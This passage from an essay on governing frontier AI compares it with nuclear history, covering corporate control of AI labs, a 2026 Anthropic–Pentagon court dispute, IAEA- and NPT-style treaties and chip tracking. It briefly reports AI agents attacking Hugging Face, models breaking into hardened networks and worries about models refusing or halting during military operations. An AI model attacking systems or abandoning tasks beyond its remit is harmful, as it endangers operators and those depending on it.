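Rules are different because their details determine who bears the burden. A company can sincerely believe that AI might kill millions and still prefer a danger threshold that its next model falls below, or an evaluator it gets on with. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, wrote in support of Amodei that the pace of research is "too important to be left to the labs" and that governments should step in as they do for nuclear power (quoted in the Tribune's *Direction is correct*). Regulators will need the companies' evidence,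 since nobody else can see inside a training run, but they don't need the companies to choose the thresholds or pay the inspectors.

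## Should private companies own technology this dangerous?

Regulators can supervise a company without owning it, as they do with banks. Daalder wants advanced AI to be publicly owned, partly on the grounds that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. American nuclear law gives private companies a larger role than this suggests.

### What nuclear law lets companies own

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material a state monopoly. It created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and nearly every plant that could make them. Companies could mine uranium ore, but they could not own a power reactor. Congress didn't have to seize any private property to do this, because the Army had paid for the plants during the war and no private nuclear industry existed.

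Congress then gave up much of the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. A 1964 law let companies own the fuel too, and required power companies to switch from leasing it to buying it by mid-1973. In 1998 the government sold its uranium enrichment company to investors for about $1.9 billion.

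Governments have kept ownership of nuclear warheads, but private organisations have helped to make them from the start. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and the government reimbursed its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar. AT&T managed Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, from 1949 to 1993, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs it now.

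| What | Who owns it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Federal government | Armed forces |
| Weapons laboratories and factories | Federal government | Companies and universities under contract |
| Power reactors and their fuel | Mostly private companies | Licensed operators |

Daalder is right that no company may own or sell a nuclear weapon, but companies do build them to government order. They can't keep the weapons or decide where they go. If AI were treated the same way, Anthropic's engineers could keep working there while the government owned the model weights and chose who could run them. If AI were treated like nuclear reactors, Anthropic would keep the weights but need a licence. Nuclear law can't settle which arrangement suits AI, because it depends on warheads and power stations being separate objects, whereas the same AI model can do a company's accounts and break into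 its network.

### Who controls frontier AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) estimates that around five companies are in the AI race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. It estimates that markets may have to finance up to $9 trillion of capital spending over five years. For 2026 alone, Fortune reported plans for about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat more than $35 billion in today's money, so these four companies plan to spend roughly twenty times as much in a single year.

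A few people hold most of the power within the companies. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together have about half the votes at Alphabet. The recent share sale by SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to build in restraints. Both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. When OpenAI took this form in October 2025, its original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%. But the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. At first, almost the same people sat on both boards,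 including Sam Altman, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Shareholders elect the rest, but a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can outvote all public shareholders combined.

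The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to replace enough directors to form a board that would dismiss him. The trust's independence is also limited, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed in 2023. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

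OpenAI has already shown how such a restraint can fail. In November 2023 its non-profit board fired Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed its trust, thought it could happen. Hadfield's view is more convincing. No one legally overruled OpenAI's board, but staff could leave and investors could take their money elsewhere, and a trust can't prevent either.

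### Chief executives and the power to launch

In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares these executives to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and notes that many people think even an elected president shouldn't have that power. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule, according to polls, and some other nuclear states divide the decision. Gibbons finds similar unease about AI. For example, a former colleague of Altman's told another that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

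Gibbons concludes that decisions to release models need institutional guardrails. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports that conclusion better than it supports public ownership. If the problem is one person deciding alone, handing an AI company to the government could make it worse by giving the president sole authority over AI as well as nuclear weapons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested who has the final say over how the government uses a company's AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District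 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, if it refused. His alternative was to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on his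 terms, which would have treated a company he was threatening to label a danger to the armed forces as essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation, under two laws, followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, told him by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

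Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, the Pentagon and its contractors could not use Claude for military work, but other agencies could use it.

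On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the law in question covers sabotage by an adversary, and that nobody had shown any such sabotage. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

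The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The main legal difference was the wording of the two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute that Anthropic lacked hostile motives. The majority read the second law as not requiring such motives, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

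The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin's explanation fits the timing better, since Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and the threats began only after the dispute became public. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling now governs Pentagon contracts.

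On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The article also says the military had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

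### The private bomb maker

The government's supporters saw the dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the most vivid version of this argument. The firm has invested in Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI.

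a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* imagines that in 1945 a private firm, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy two. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs the firm, will sell him only bombs with a switch that disarms them over populated areas, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal for the firm itself. If AI is as powerful as Amodei thinks, the essay argues, this is the world we live in. Anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must then explain why its makers deserve it more.

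The argument about McBombalds's own arsenal is good, because Anthropic's unelected staff have access to models that the public and most of the government can't use. But the parable changes the facts of the dispute in ways that help the Pentagon. Anthropic had a contract but no switch to enforce it. McBombalds is the only seller of atomic bombs, whereas Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Truman wants to use the bomb against an enemy in wartime, while one of the two uses Anthropic refused was the surveillance of Americans.

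In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. Officials considered a demonstration and rejected it. The scientists could not withhold the bomb, which is how a16z thinks it should be, but this also made their advice easy to ignore.

Seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the D.C. Circuit that its decision would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor". They added that no company could promise to keep its products safe if the Pentagon could blacklist companies over any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills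 Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk too.

Anthropic's dispute with the government shows that a state can put great pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. Anthropic was able to refuse to sign a contract, but the government responded with measures that the company said could cost it billions of dollars. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that private companies can dictate to the state.

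### A national project

Proposals for a national AI project range from large government contracts to a complete takeover. The Manhattan Project that the congressional commission recommended in 2024 would leave the companies privately owned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he believed no start-up could handle superintelligence.

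One advantage of a single project would be security. A government can screen staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence services against foreign spies in ways that a company can't, although Soviet spies did get into the Manhattan Project. Merging the American companies would also end the race among them, but not the race with China, which might intensify because Beijing would probably see a national AI project as a military one. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered a single Western project and leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate power.

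A takeover would be much harder now than it was in 1946. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public. A president also couldn't simply order a takeover, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government also has little expertise of its own. Ferguson notes that its AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million, less than some companies pay one senior researcher.

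### A joint laboratory

Other proposals would share ownership among countries, an idea that goes back to the Baruch Plan. Many are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

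CERN shows that governments can share the cost of expensive machines, but it is a poor precedent for keeping secrets because it publishes its results and does no military work. Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s, is closer to what an AI laboratory would need. It has supplied reactor fuel for half a century under the supervision of three governments. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its bomb. An AI laboratory with staff from many countries would face the same risk of theft.

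Members would also have to agree on who was in charge. Forethought has suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, and the United States began with about 61% of them. A similar arrangement might persuade the United States to join, but it would give China little reason to. A joint laboratory that left China out would be a larger version of a national project. One that claimed a worldwide monopoly would need a way to check that nobody else was building the same thing.

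### Selling Anthropic to Europe

Daalder suggested that Amodei and Anthropic's investors offer the company to the European Union instead of selling shares to the public. He thinks the EU has shown a real commitment to regulation and safety. Anthropic chose to sell shares to the public. Buying the company at its November valuation would now use up most of the roughly €2 trillion that the European Commission has proposed for the EU's entire 2028–2034 budget.

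Price isn't the only obstacle to a sale. The founders hold a majority of the general shareholder votes, and the American government can block foreign purchases on national security grounds. An administration that barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos models to foreigners for part of June would be unlikely to let foreigners buy the company. The sale would also leave OpenAI, Google and the other developers racing as before, against a competitor that had to answer to 27 governments. The idea is more useful for asking which public body anyone would trust with the technology.

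### What governments did with the bomb

Government ownership of nuclear weapons did not make their owners careful. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the German programme was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned this, but hardly anyone followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb in July. The war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue, but because of secrecy, neither the public nor most of Congress could ask whether that reason was good enough. Einstein, whose letter had helped to start the American effort, later called signing that letter his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks.

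Hanford was publicly owned, yet its externalities were as serious as any that a private company has imposed. The government and its contractors made plutonium there until 1987 and left more than 200 million litres of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In December 1949 they deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

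The AEC also had a conflict of interest, because Congress expected it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories voiced doubts about emergency cooling systems. The commission had played down those doubts. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

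Much of this happened during a world war or the early Cold War, and a government would probably handle a laboratory better today. But AI would bring back some of the same conditions, including a feared rival, secrecy and officials who believe that delay is dangerous. The American reactors that Hausman studied became safer after private companies bought them, under inspectors who did not work for those companies. A national AI laboratory would need inspectors at least as independent, with the authority to stop a project that the president wanted.

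### Why AI gives a government more power than the bomb

A state monopoly on nuclear weapons is tolerable partly because the weapons are nearly useless for governing. AI could help a government read citizens' messages, replace a reluctant civil service or break up a protest, none of which a warhead can do. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. A government with enough capable AI agents would need fewer of them.

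Gibbons counts the military's refusal to carry out an unlawful launch among the guardrails on a president. In the Anthropic case, however, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated a model that might disobey as a security risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An army of AI agents that never refused would remove one of the last checks on whoever gave the orders, but commanders also need weapons that work, and a model that stopped halfway through a rescue could get people killed.

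This is the strongest reason not to let a single government control frontier AI. But it isn't a reason to trust the companies, since a chief executive with the same agents would have the same power and even less of a mandate.

### Spreading control more widely

Competition law is one way to keep anyone from gaining too much control. Regulators could stop the largest companies from buying their rivals or using their hold on cloud computing to favour their own models. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. But more rivals usually make a race more dangerous, at least in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Regulators could avoid some of that danger by opening up the markets around frontier AI, such as cloud services, without trying to create more frontier developers.

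Open-weight models disperse control further. Once a model is published, neither its developer nor a government can withdraw it from users, and researchers can examine it without permission. Hugging Face had to rely on an open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. But criminals and the Pentagon can download these models too. If one had been as good as Claude, the Pentagon could have used it without Anthropic's agreement. Publishing the weights also doesn't distribute the chips needed to run them. An organisation with a million chips can run vastly more copies than a citizen with a laptop, so most of the power would stay with large companies and states.

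Requiring more than one party to approve a decision may be a better way to divide control. Under the two-person rule in American nuclear forces, nobody may be alone with a warhead or arm one alone, though the rule doesn't apply to the president's order to launch. Regardless of who owns an AI company, a similar rule could require the company to get outside approval before it releases a dangerous model, and a government to get a court's approval before it uses one against its own citizens.

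## Could international nuclear controls be adapted to AI?

Courts can stop a company, and sometimes a president, but they can't make one nuclear-armed country obey another, so governments that wanted to limit nuclear weapons had to find ways to check on each other. It took them about 25 years to get from the first serious proposal to a working system. Most plans for an AI treaty borrow something from that system.

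### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They thought inspection alone would fail if countries kept such plants, because the same plant can be used for power or for bombs and inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. If the authority alone could lawfully run these plants, finding one in anyone else's hands would prove a violation.

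The financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled later. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

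Hatz reviews research that attributes the failure to secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty, as well as the American lead that Daalder stresses and the Soviet fear that this lead would become permanent. Neither superpower wanted to move first, because that meant trusting the other. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the leading country had to stop before it could inspect its rival's data centres, or if the rival had to open them before the leader stopped.

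### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would get help with nuclear power if they promised not to use it for weapons, and an agency would check that they kept the promise. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and inspect its use.

Under the agency's standard agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

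missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should have 510 left. If inspectors measure 507, they have to find out whether the other three kilograms are stuck in the pipes, were measured wrongly or were stolen.

Three kilograms is less than the 8 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. But a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1% could have 80 kilograms unaccounted for, or ten bombs' worth, without anyone doing anything wrong. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

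Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret enrichment programme, even though they had been checking its declared material for years. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice in countries that accept it.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

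The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signing in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspections mandatory for most of the world. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, these members could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also agreed not to export nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to non-nuclear states unless the material would be subject to inspection.

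The nuclear powers kept their promise to share technology better than their promise to disarm. The number of warheads worldwide rose until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. According to a study that Hatz cites, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. In 1946, by contrast, only the United States had the bomb.

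### How much credit the treaty deserves

Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 nuclear states was a warning about what might happen by the 1970s, so comparing it with today's nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) credits a robust non-proliferation regime with containing the spread. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives most of the credit to the states themselves, because the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb.

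The two are hard to separate, because countries that didn't want the bomb had the least reason to refuse the treaty. But the treaty may also have made countries want the bomb less, because a government has less reason to build one out of fear when it can see that its neighbour's nuclear plants are being inspected.

The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan by offering security guarantees and access to its markets, and by threatening to withdraw military support, according to Digi24. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons programmes after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear states, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

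Military force has also had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq went on to build the secret enrichment programme that inspectors found ten years later. The system can fail even when inspectors succeed. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Luck is the main reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. No inspector or treaty played a part in his decision. Governments can adapt nuclear inspections and export rules to AI, but they can't reproduce the judgement Petrov showed that night.

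### Why chips could play the part of uranium

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both turn a scarce input into something dangerous in a large plant that uses a lot of power.

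A calculation shows why a large training run is hard to hide. Regulators often measure training by the number of arithmetical operations it takes, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold for extra scrutiny. The number of chips needed is

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

A good AI chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The whole training run would therefore take about 32,000 chips. At roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $1 billion, and with cooling they would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but even a full year of training would take about 8,000.

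It is easier to count AI chips than to find out what they are used for. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* warns that someone visiting a data centre would find it much harder to tell chips used for permitted work from chips used for something forbidden.

Belfield proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register, and inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips in a data centre, checking 300 at random would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time. Random checks work very well, but only in data centres that inspectors know about. In Iraq, the problem was sites that inspectors didn't know about.

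Chips could also report where they are. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a genuine reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require these checks. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids all three.

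### What chip counting would miss

Training keeps getting more efficient. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, the example above would change quickly, even with no improvement in the chips:

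| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 |

The trend may slow, and some improvements may help only very large training runs. Still, there is no equivalent trend for uranium. A better bomb design can use somewhat less material, but not two thousand times less.

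Because of this trend, regulators also have to decide what a threshold is for. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest models. That would let abilities that were once at the frontier spread without scrutiny. Keeping danger below a fixed level would require lowering the threshold about threefold every year, and it would eventually cover ordinary computers.

Developers might also split a training run among many smaller sites, each too small to attract attention. Belfield concedes that big advances in distributed training or efficiency would greatly weaken the case for these institutions.

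Even with perfect control of training, anyone who obtained a model's finished weights could copy them. In June, the US government tried to control access directly by barring foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models for part of the month. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

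### An IAEA for AI

Belfield proposes building an international AI agency in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models and agree on methods, then turn them into common standards at international summits. The agency would check companies' published promises against independent findings, and only later inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology by helping members gain access to AI and share its benefits.

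Critics have objected that governments don't agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software and that the IAEA failed. Belfield replies that test results would help settle the disagreement about danger, that training requires huge physical plants, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The reply about plants is good but covers only training, so an agency could inspect every large data centre and still not know who was running a stolen model.

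Time is a bigger problem. The IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its inspection model, and Belfield expects an AI agency to need years or decades too. Domestic regulation, which was supposed to come first, has partly gone backwards. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had introduced the 10²⁶ reporting threshold.

In Washington in February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed nuclear lessons for AI. They wanted international engagement but doubted that an IAEA-style body would suit AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The federation's policy options lean towards smaller steps, such as regular talks, incident reports and shared norms. These are easier to start, but they wouldn't stop a government that had decided to race to develop AI.

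### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give an agency a way to make countries cooperate by banning exports of large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that stopped complying would lose its supply but could regain it by improving. Stockpiling wouldn't help for long, because chips soon become outdated. Belfield thinks only a handful of allies would need to take an active part, since the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

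Such an agreement would encourage smuggling and give China more reason to make its own chips. It would also divide the world into countries that are allowed to have advanced AI and countries that are not. Belfield answers that American export controls already have most of these effects, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to join.

That is a fair defence when the chip agreement is compared with the present arrangement, but it is less convincing when the agreement is compared with the NPT. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers promised non-nuclear states eventual disarmament, even if they kept that promise badly. The chip agreement has no promise that the leading AI countries will ever give anything up.

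Belfield also considers smuggling relatively small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If gathered in one place, that many chips could complete the training run in the example four times within 90 days. Smuggling on that scale may not close the gap with American companies, but it is far more than a system meant to catch a single secret project could allow.

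### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher and colleagues, who work there, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
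- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research into better training methods, and check by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.
- Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside would face sanctions, and in the last resort members could disrupt their projects.

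The numbers fit together fairly well. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. But if efficiency tripled each year, that five-year delay would soon offer much less protection. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

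The ban would already have applied to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limits are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI version, says that its numbers are guesses. It notes that NPT members also settled inspection details separately from the treaty.

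According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, owners could keep their data centres if they accepted monitoring. Companies could continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt include the whole world because a partial one wouldn't last. They estimate that Chinese companies would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

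Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence is worse, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of it. That reply is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting real surveillance to prevent an uncertain danger.

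Scher and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the halt must come before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would take more intrusive checks. Models have since broken into hardened networks, and Amodei says they do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed now would probably need some of those extra checks.

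### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that want the same treaty can fail to agree on how to check compliance. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

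If seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious sites, but no calculation could have shown that seven visits were safe and three weren't. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Each visit would also have given inspectors a chance to spy on the host country.

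The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they did not agree on a full ban. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Better instruments didn't fully solve the problem either. Countries adopted a complete ban in 1996, with a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it has not taken effect because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

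Daley applies this history to a limited AI agreement, in which Washington and Beijing would declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have warning of a rival's breakthrough. A jointly run office would compare data centre records with lists of chips, and ask for a visit if they didn't match.

Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Records detailed enough to prove that nobody is cheating could also reveal how a company trains its models. If the parties make the records less precise to protect secrets, cheating becomes harder to rule out. Better AI analysis would catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data. Domestic politicians could use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

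Chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the details would help, and so would inspections limited to a few agreed questions. But Daley warns that no inspection system can create a shared interest in restraint. A side that thinks a small lead could become permanent has little reason to warn its rival.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

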